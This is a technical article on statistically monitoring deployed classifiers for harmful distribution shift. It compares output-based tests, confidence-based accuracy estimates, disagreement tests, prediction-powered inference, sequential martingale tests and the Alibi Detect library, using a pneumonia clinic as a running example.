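### Do outputs ignore harmless changes?

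A classifier's decisions depend on an input only through the output, so a test on the outputs can't detect input changes that leave the outputs the same. This suggests that output tests should raise fewer alarms over harmless shifts than tests on inputs or features. In small samples of MNIST images, for example, the output test usually missed blur, which hardly affected accuracy.

But outputs also change for harmless reasons, such as when pneumonia becomes more common. Accuracy can also fall while the outputs stay the same. This happens when a drop in pneumonia cases and a rise in false positives cancel out, or when a concept shift changes the correct labels but not the inputs.

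A short formula shows when the argument holds. Let r(z) be the probability that the hard prediction is right when the softmax output is z. Then

accuracy = average of r(z) over all inputs

Accuracy can't change unless r or the distribution of z changes. BBSD tests only the distribution of z. To conclude from the absence of an alarm that accuracy is unchanged, the user must also assume that r is unchanged, meaning that an output of (0.95, 0.05) is right as often as it was during validation. A new machine, a new disease or a new diagnostic guideline can break this assumption.

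The argument for testing outputs is therefore reasonable when the team has grounds to believe the probabilities are still as reliable as before. Without such grounds, an output test only filters out changes that don't affect the classifier's outputs, including some that affect whether those outputs are correct.

### Estimating accuracy from the softmax outputs

If r were known for the new data, the user could compute accuracy without labels. Several methods make an assumption about r instead. They combine the classifier's known accuracy on source data with a confidence score, such as the highest probability in each softmax output.

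**Average confidence** is the mean of the classifier's highest softmax probability for each input in the new data. It equals accuracy if the classifier is calibrated, at least on average, on that data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that it usually overestimates accuracy, because many classifiers are overconfident.

**Difference of confidences**, which the same paper proposes, corrects for the overconfidence seen on source data:

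estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − new confidence)

The difference of confidences is the change in a classifier's average confidence between two datasets. It equals the change in accuracy only if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on both datasets, so the classifier may be overconfident as long as it is equally overconfident on each. "Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions" tested this measure as a predictor of accuracy, along with distances between distributions such as MMD, and found it surprisingly informative about both artificial and natural shifts.

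*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduces **average thresholded confidence**. The user chooses a confidence threshold on source data so that the number of wrong predictions above it equals the number of right predictions below it. The share of source inputs above the threshold then equals the source accuracy. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the new data, and it is accurate if the two counts are still equal there.

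Suppose a digit classifier has 92% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the reference set. On new images, its average confidence is 88%, and 83% of the images exceed the threshold that 92% of the reference images exceed.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 88% | 88% |
| Difference of confidences | 92% − (95% − 88%) | 85% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share above the threshold | 83% |

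All three estimates will be too high if the classifier makes many confident mistakes on the new images. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) measured how common such mistakes are by splitting four image datasets into familiar and novel examples of the same classes. Networks were less accurate on the novel examples and made highly confident mistakes much more often. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew, which violates the assumptions behind both average confidence and the difference of confidences.

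The clinic example shows that no refinement of these formulas can solve the problem in general. Suppose the new machine makes one in nine healthy patients look like a pneumonia patient, with the same distribution of softmax outputs as real cases. This raises the false positive rate to 14.4%. The overall distribution of outputs is then the same as if pneumonia had doubled, so any method that uses only the outputs must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases. The true accuracy is 86.0% with the new machine and 94.0% with doubled pneumonia, so the estimate is wrong by at least four points in at least one of them.

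The usual methods would give the accuracy expected under the harmless explanation. Suppose the average confidence on source data is 90% for sick patients and 95% for healthy ones, which matches the accuracy in each group. Average confidence and difference of confidences then both estimate accuracy at 94.0%. That estimate is correct if pneumonia has doubled, but eight points too high if the machine caused the shift.

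*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) adds another signal, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. A failing classifier often assigns too many inputs to a few classes. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet, this spread had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy. It therefore put the test sets in nearly the right order of accuracy, but it doesn't give the accuracy of each one. The classes in ImageNet-C are also equally common. Under label shift, the predictions can become less even because the classes themselves are less evenly distributed, without any loss of accuracy.

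None of these estimates is guaranteed unless its assumption holds, and a team can't verify the assumption on the new data without labels. The team can, however, test the methods on earlier periods for which labels have since arrived. If the estimates were accurate through several past changes of season or equipment, they deserve some trust for similar changes in the future.

### Tests that try to detect only harmful shifts

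A test can change its null hypothesis instead of estimating accuracy. In Kamulete's D-SOS test (2022), the null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantially worse than the reference sample. The user gives every input an outlier score, such as its distance from typical source data or the classifier's uncertainty. The test checks whether high scores are more common in the new sample, giving the most weight to the highest ones. The p-value comes from a permutation test, so the false alarm rate stays at the chosen level when the two samples have the same distribution.

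If the score is one minus the highest softmax probability, the test would raise an alarm if dust on the scanner made the classifier less confident, but not if a sharper scanner made it more confident. This avoids some pointless alarms. However, the test counts a shift as harmful only if scores rise, so it misses confident mistakes for the same reason that the confidence estimates do.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) takes a different approach, called Detectron. The training data may determine the right answer for some new inputs but not for others. Detectron tests this by training alternative classifiers that perform as well as the original on source data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If the alternatives can disagree easily, the training data give little reason to trust the original classifier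 on those inputs.

The procedure needs the original training data, the new inputs and a set of unseen source inputs for comparison:

1. Train a classifier to predict the correct labels on the training data and any class except the original prediction on the new inputs.
2. Train another classifier in the same way, but only on the new inputs where no earlier one has disagreed. Repeat this several times.
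3. Compute the share of new inputs on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the original.
4. Do the same with the unseen source inputs in place of the new ones.
5. Raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the new inputs.

Disagreement gets a small weight in training, which keeps the alternatives from losing accuracy on source data. With 20 new inputs, each disagreement counts for 1/21 of a correct training example, so all 20 together count for less than one additional correct answer.

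Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if an alternative classifier is sufficiently likely to disagree with the deployed one more often on unseen new inputs than on unseen source inputs, the input distribution must have changed. The theorem requires holding some new inputs out of training. Detectron doesn't do this, because ten or twenty inputs are too few to split, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the test they recommend. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the distribution has shifted, not that accuracy has fallen.

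*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes D3M, which is related to Detectron but needs neither the training data nor any retraining after deployment. D3M requires a classifier trained with a special last layer that produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. Sampling from this distribution gives many slightly different sets of predictions. D3M compares each set with the classifier's normal predictions and records the highest disagreement rate. It first does this for many batches of held-out source data, then raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is above, say, 90% of the source rates. D3M isn't a black box test, because it can't monitor an existing classifier that lacks the special layer.

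The paper compares both methods with BBSD on three datasets where classifiers are known to lose accuracy. The heart disease and tissue data come from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected counterpart to the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a stated significance level of 0.10.

| Dataset | BBSD | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
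| Heart disease | 13%, 22%, 46% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 38%, 25%, 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 7%, 5%, 12% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 16%, 38%, 87% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

With so few inputs, BBSD was clearly weaker than the other methods. On CIFAR-10.1, its detection rate was no better than the false alarm rate. On the tissue images, it performed nearly as well as the other methods when given 50 inputs, so their advantage may matter less to a hospital that collects hundreds of images a week. D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points.

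All three shifts in the table were harmful, so a test that detected every shift would score 100%, and the results don't show whether Detectron and D3M can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The same paper provides better evidence using hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, unlike some of the other methods. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups, performance fell sharply and all the methods, including BBSD, detected the shift.

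The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version with two classes and no concept shift. If no alternative classifier disagrees with the original more on the new data than on source data, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. But when the original classifier is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on source data that a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement. The detection rate then stays close to the false alarm rate, no matter how many new inputs there are.

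If accuracy has fallen and the true labelling rule is among the alternatives, that rule disagrees with the classifier more often than before. To show the converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, the paper requires the disagreement between the classifier and an alternative to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the classifier's error rate on source data. But the share of inputs on which two fixed classifiers disagree can't rise by more than the total variation distance, so no real shift meets this condition. High disagreement is therefore a sign that accuracy has become uncertain, but the classifier may still be right.

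### What a few labels add

A small number of labels can resolve some of this uncertainty. The two explanations for the clinic's 22% differ most in the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia, which is 82% if pneumonia has doubled and 41% if false positives have risen. Suppose doctors confirm the diagnoses of ten randomly chosen flagged patients, and the team concludes that the machine is at fault if five or more turn out to be healthy. The team would reach that conclusion about 2% of the time if pneumonia had doubled and about 82% of the time if false positives had risen. Ten labels can help this much because the team has only two explanations to choose between. Estimating accuracy without such a shortlist takes many more labels.

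Prediction-powered inference makes those labels go further by combining them with unlabelled data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply it to a classifier in use. A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the true labels show how far off the result is:

estimated error = synthetic error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − synthetic error on labelled inputs)

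Suppose a second model disagrees with the clinic's classifier on 8% of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 labelled X-rays, the classifier is wrong on 12% and the second model disagrees with it on 9%. The estimated error rate is 8% + 12% − 9% = 11%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, because its systematic mistakes affect both disagreement rates and cancel out on average.

A good second model makes the estimate more precise. Zhang and colleagues derive the best weight for the synthetic terms from the correlation between the true and synthetic errors. With one label for every 15 unlabelled inputs, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about 23%, as much as collecting 31% more labels would. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 60%.

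The monitor raises an alarm when the average error since deployment is demonstrably higher than the source error by more than a user-set tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring runs and whatever kind of shift occurs, including concept shift, which no unlabelled test can guarantee to detect. But the labelled inputs must be a random sample of the current ones, so a clinic that confirms diagnoses only for flagged patients doesn't meet this condition.

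In one experiment, noise in CIFAR-10 images gradually increased, and one labelled and 15 unlabelled images were available at each step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor, which used both kinds of image, raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. In another experiment, on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

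The unlabelled data shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. These gains are useful but modest, and the default total limit on false alarms was a lenient 25%. Most of the benefit over an unlabelled monitor comes from having labels at all. Using a better second model to supply the synthetic labels also helps. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 450 with the strongest of five models and step 509 with the weakest.

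### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

If no new labels are available, a team can apply the observed shift to old labeled data and measure accuracy there. The simplest version is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old inputs that resemble the new ones. For example, if a clinic now sees twice as many patients over 80, the classifier's old results on that group count twice as much. This method assumes that the change is a covariate shift.

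Leest and colleagues show how this can fail when the data are faulty, using a model that predicts whether customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. But a failed link between two database tables could instead have replaced the true figures with zeros, and then customers are no more likely to cancel than before. The model's inputs can look the same in both cases.

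The study simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimal transport suits faulty records because it moves reference inputs towards the new ones while keeping their labels.

| Cause | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | **0.01** | 0.41 |
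| Table link fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.05** |
| Both | **0.06** | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but for the other it made the estimate worse than making no correction. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

Their solution, which they call online model testing, treats the two causes separately. It needs labelled reference data, the new inputs, and records from the data pipeline that show which faults have occurred:

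1. Introduce the same faults into the reference data. If age is now missing for 60% of customers, delete it for 60% of the reference customers and fill the gaps as the live system does.
2. Weight the reference customers so that they match the new ones on variables that the faults haven't affected.
3. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

The combined method gives an accurate estimate if the records reveal the relevant faults, the reference data cover the kinds of customers now present, and the unaffected variables capture how the customers have changed. It has no statistical guarantee beyond these assumptions. In experiments with missing values on the cancellation data, its average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. On twelve other datasets, the corresponding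 errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points. However, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than the combined method for the F1 score of a loan default model with missing values.

The researchers simulated the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method full knowledge of them. When they hid some of the faults, the estimates became less accurate but remained useful. All the data were tabular. Simulating the effect of a new scanner on old X-rays would be much harder than deleting a column from a table.

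The method can also estimate how much repairing one fault would improve performance. These estimates show how poorly the size of a shift predicts its harm. In one simulated week, a link to customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would have improved performance little. In another, bringing out-of-date listening figures up to date would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision.

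In week 8 of the same simulation, performance fell sharply and the method missed it. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, at the same time as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. The true outcomes became available only after 37 days, so a team relying on the estimate would have learned of the drop more than a month late.

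## Running the test again and again

A team that tests every week at a significance level of 0.05 takes a 5% chance of a false alarm 52 times a year. If the tests are independent and nothing shifts, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

and the team can expect 2.6 of them. A valid test is therefore not yet a valid monitor.

Weekly BBSD tests are not independent, because they all use the same reference set. For simplicity, suppose the test compares the average of one output and the reference set is as large as one week's data. False alarms then cluster, so the chance of at least one in a year falls to about 63%, although the expected number is still 2.6. If the reference average is exactly right, only 0.6% of weeks produce a false alarm. If it is two standard errors off, 22% of weeks do, or about 11 a year. With a reference set ten times as large as a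 week's data, an error of two standard errors matters much less, but the tests are nearly independent again, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to 92%.

### How much data to test at once

A long window of recent inputs can reveal smaller shifts than a short one, but it responds later because inputs from before the shift stay in the window and dilute the newer ones.

In the clinic example, 10% of patients have pneumonia and the classifier flags 13.5%. The clinic sees 100 patients a day, has 10,000 reference outputs and slides its window forward with each patient. If the prevalence rises to 20%, the flagged share rises to 22%, so the true KS gap is at least 0.085 once the window contains only patients seen after the rise. When those patients fill half the window, the gap is half as large. The table shows how long the expected gap takes to reach the KS threshold for a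 single test at the 0.05 level.

| Window | Threshold | Prevalence rises to 15% | To 20% | To 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.136 | Never | Never | 0.8 days |
| 1 week | 0.053 | Never | 4.4 days | 2.2 days |
| 4 weeks | 0.029 | 19 days | 9.6 days | 4.8 days |

"Never" means that the expected gap stays below the threshold, though chance can still push an observed gap over it. No single window is best for all three outbreaks, so a team may want to run a short and a long one together and count both tests in its error budget. If it tests separate batches instead of a sliding window, it also has to wait for the current batch to fill. Almansour and Tonguz point out that the test's computing time adds to the delay, which matters on a drone but hardly in a clinic.

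### Dividing the error budget

The simplest remedy is to apply the Bonferroni correction over time. For 52 weekly tests and a total false alarm rate of 5%, each test gets a significance level of 0.05 / 52, or about 0.001. The correction also holds for dependent tests, so the tests can share a reference set. The threshold for the one-week window rises from 0.053 to 0.076, which is still below the 0.085 gap produced by a doubled prevalence. Bringing the threshold back to 0.053 would take about twice as much data in both the reference set and the window.

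A monitor without an end date needs levels that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, week k can get a level of 0.05 × 6 / (π²k²), because these levels add up to 0.05 over an unlimited number of weeks. The first week gets 0.03 and the 52nd gets about 0.00001. By week 52 the threshold is 0.096, and the monitor will probably miss the doubled prevalence it would have detected in the first week.

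A team that can tolerate occasional false alarms can limit how often they happen instead. The usual measure is the average run length, the average time until the first false alarm. A monitor with a finite average run length cannot also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because one is certain to come eventually, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. The average can also mislead. A monitor that raises its first false alarm on day 1 half of the time and on day 1,999 otherwise has an average run length of 1,000 days, but few teams would want it.

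### Thresholds from simulated streams

Testing after every patient makes successive results very similar, because two neighbouring windows differ by only one patient at each end. Bonferroni is then far too strict. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, instead find the right thresholds by simulation. The user chooses a window of W inputs and an expected run time, which is their term for the average run length. The procedure is then:

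1. Draw 2W − 1 inputs at random from the reference set and treat them as a stream without shift. Keep the rest as the reference.
2. Slide the window along this stream and compute the test statistic at each position.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Set the first threshold so that a fraction of 1 / (expected run time) of the streams exceeds it, and discard those streams.
5. Set the next threshold so that the same fraction of the remaining streams exceeds it, and so on.

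After 2W − 1 inputs, the window shares no inputs with the first one tested, and the threshold stays constant from then on. With these thresholds, the probability of a false alarm is the same at every step. If the threshold chosen for the first test were used throughout, this probability would drop to an unknown lower value after that test, and the monitor would be less sensitive than the user intended.

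A test with a long expected run time can still raise a false alarm early. If the clinic sets the expected run time to 10,000 patients, or 100 days, the chance of a false alarm within those 100 days is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5% over a whole year, the clinic would need an expected run time of almost 20 years.

The simulated streams come from the reference set, so they can't show whether that set is unrepresentative by chance. The resulting error is small if the reference set is much larger than the window. The procedure also assumes independent inputs. Random sampling removes any weekday pattern from the simulated streams, so the thresholds aren't adjusted for it.

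### Betting against "no shift"

Another approach replaces the p-value with the winnings from a series of bets. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, apply it to the entropy of softmax outputs and need no labels. (They use the result to adapt the classifier as well, but a monitor can leave the classifier fixed.) The test works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of every reference output.
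2. For each new input, let u be the share of reference entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has shifted, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing u, choose a bet ε between −2 and 2, using only earlier results. A positive ε is a bet that u will be above 0.5.
4. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it each time by 1 + ε(u − 0.5).
5. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

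With ε = 1, a u of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a u of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. Without a shift, u averages 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the bet. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches c is at most 1/c. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This bound holds for as long as the monitor runs, so the team can check the wealth after every patient.

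Entropy can miss a pure label shift, so the predicted probability of pneumonia is a better score for the clinic. If a sick patient gets a higher probability than a healthy one 95% of the time, doubling the prevalence raises the average u from 0.5 to 0.545. A constant bet of ε = 0.5 then makes the wealth grow by about 1% per patient, so it reaches 20 after roughly 300 patients, or three days. With more than two classes, the team can run one wealth process per class and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because an average of fair games is still fair.

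The guarantee assumes that the user knows the score's source distribution exactly. If the user estimates it from only 1,000 reference outputs, sampling error would, by a rough calculation, let a well-chosen bet reach 20 after about 6,000 patients even without any shift.

### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, rank each new score among all the scores seen so far, including those of the reference set, and break ties at random. The rank divided by the number of scores is the conformal p-value, which replaces u in the bets. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable, these p-values are exactly uniform and independent, even if the source distribution is unknown.

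The method needs a score for every observation. Most of the scores that Vovk and colleagues tried compare the prediction with the true label, which the clinic doesn't have. But the method also allows any score computed from the input alone, including a softmax output. In their experiment, the stream changed from white wines to red after 1,000 wines. A label-free score, the distance to the nearest training example, led to an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores that used the labels took between 55 and 720. Red and white wines differ a lot chemically, so this shift was easy to see in the inputs.

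Ville's rule is slow to detect a shift after a long quiet period. During that period the multiplier averages 1, but typical wealth shrinks, because rare paths with enormous winnings pull the average up. In the clinic example, the constant bet loses about 1% per patient before the outbreak and gains about 1% per patient afterwards. If the outbreak starts after 10,000 patients, the bet needs roughly another 10,000 to win back its losses. A more cautious betting strategy loses less, but in simulations by Vovk and colleagues its median wealth after a million observations was still only 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

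They therefore add two classical procedures. CUSUM raises an alarm when the wealth has grown by a factor of c since any earlier time. Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the growth factors since each earlier time and compares the sum with c. Both have an average run length of at least c, so both will eventually raise a false alarm, but the timing varies widely. With c set to one million, a quarter of the simulated Shiryaev-Roberts runs without a shift ended before 320,000 observations.

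Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay under Ville's rule can grow in proportion to the time before the shift, and that the conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts can also be far from optimal. To solve this, they divide the initial wealth of 1 into shares and start a new round of betting with one share at every observation, so bets that start just after the shift carry no earlier losses. In one simulation, they make the share for observation k proportional to 1/k^1.1, and the restarted version is about 350 times faster for the latest shift they tried. With the same shares, the clinic would need about 1,500 patients instead of more than 10,000.

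Any conformal method can detect a shift only for a limited time, though, because new inputs join the pool used to rank later ones, and the shifted data gradually become normal. Once half of the pool comes from after the shift, the average p-value is only half as far from 0.5 as it was just after the shift, and the martingale grows a quarter as fast even with the best possible bet. Vovk and colleagues saw some of their martingales stop growing for this reason.

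*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted martingale that is meant to ignore mild covariate shifts, such as when a sepsis model starts to receive more young adults, a group it already handles well. A second model estimates how much more common each kind of patient has become, and the test uses these ratios to weight its comparisons between scores. A separate, unweighted martingale on the inputs determines when the weighting begins. If both martingales end up high, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the weighted one does, the cause is probably a concept shift.

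On medical spending data, a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm over a harmless covariate shift, but the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale detected a concept shift in the same data after 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracked the model's errors directly.

The weighted test needs accurate ratios and a label for every new observation. It also requires that the next observation, given the past values, not depend on their order. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample to their original theorem. They say their experiments remain valid because the covariate shift setting they test meets the condition. The need for labels is the bigger obstacle for BBSD, because with a score that depends only on the input, weighting by accurate ratios would remove every difference the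 test could find.

### Ordinary variation and related inputs

All of these guarantees assume that the data have exactly the same distribution during normal operation, but real data vary with the weekday, the season and the mix of users. Suppose the share of flagged users of an online symptom checker is 2.5 percentage points higher at weekends than in the reference set. With 10,000 reference outputs and 10,000 users a day, the KS threshold is 0.019, so the test will raise an alarm on most weekend days. At a clinic with 100 patients a day, the threshold is 0.136, so the test will rarely detect the same difference.

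Such alarms are correct, since the distribution did change, but nobody needs them. To avoid them, the user can make every window cover whole weeks, compare Saturdays with Saturdays, or use last winter as the reference for this one. The user can also compute the KS gap between the reference set and each of, say, 52 past weeks in which the classifier worked well, and raise an alarm only when a new week's gap is larger than all of these. If the weeks are exchangeable, an ordinary new week has a 1/53 chance, or about 2%, of raising an alarm. That still means about one false alarm a year, and a lower rate requires a longer history.

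Inputs that arrive close together also tend to resemble each other. If neighbouring outputs have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance of an average triples, and a test of the average at the 0.05 level has a false alarm rate of about 26%. In a betting test, a high u makes the next one likely to be high, so a bettor who follows the latest results can win a lot of money without any shift. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. This removes patterns within a batch, but the batches can still differ from each other.

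### Renewing the reference set

A reference set can become outdated even if the classifier stays the same. After an alarm, the team may find that the clinic now serves a new district and confirm with labels that the classifier works there. The old reference set would then trigger an alarm every week, so this is a good time to replace it. Each replacement starts a new monitor with its own chance of a false alarm. If the team runs four monitors in a year, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 20%, unless the team divides a single 5% among them.

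Renewing the reference set automatically is more dangerous. Suppose the share of flagged patients rises by half a percentage point every month, and the clinic compares each four-week period of 2,800 patients with the one before. The true gap is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.036, so the test will almost never detect the rise. After 17 months, the share has risen by 8.5 points, as much as if the prevalence had doubled. With a fixed reference set of 10,000, the expected gap passes the threshold of 0.029 in the sixth month. Guan and colleagues warn that this kind of gradual decline can go unnoticed in medical AI. A team that wants a rolling reference should also keep the original and test against both.

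### Proposals for health care

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical monitoring should consist of tests with explicit error rates. The first test checks whether the data have changed. If they have, a second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the clinic sets in advance. The team then looks for the patient groups that the change affects and collects labels from them first. This order reduces the number of labels needed, but if the first test uses only unlabelled data, it can't detect a pure concept shift and so won't trigger the second.

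Dolin and colleagues frame each question as a comparison between two points in time, so a hospital that repeats it still needs one of the remedies above. The number of tests also grows with the number of patient groups. Twenty groups tested weekly at the 0.05 level would give about 52 false alarms a year. For this case they point to online procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Some of these procedures accept e-values, a class of statistics that includes the wealth from a betting test. Controlling the share of false alarms suits a hospital that expects some real shifts, because if there are none, every alarm is false.

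### What Alibi Detect implements

Seldon's *Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for its Alibi Detect library, covers both single and repeated tests. It describes separate tests with a Bonferroni or false discovery rate correction, MMD on a network's softmax outputs, and a KS test on the entropy. The significance level of these offline detectors applies to one batch, so running one every week for a year at the 5% level again gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

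The online detectors take an expected run time instead and set their thresholds by simulation, much as Cobb and colleagues, who worked at Seldon, propose. Seldon's *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy* explains that these detectors process one input at a time and assume a large, fixed reference set. Seldon notes in the source code that when a detector tests several numbers separately, the expected run time is accurate only if those numbers are independent. Softmax outputs are not independent, so a team can use online MMD on the whole vector or monitor a single output. A clinic that stores only "flagged" or "not flagged" can use the detector for yes-or-no data described in Seldon's *Online Fisher’s Exact Test*.

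According to Seldon, one of the online base classes simulates 1,000 streams by default. That is too few to locate the first threshold when the expected run time is 10,000 patients, because only one stream in 10,000 should exceed it. Seldon describes the library in its documentation as "source-available", a term that can cover licences with restrictions, so a company should read the terms before building a monitor on it.
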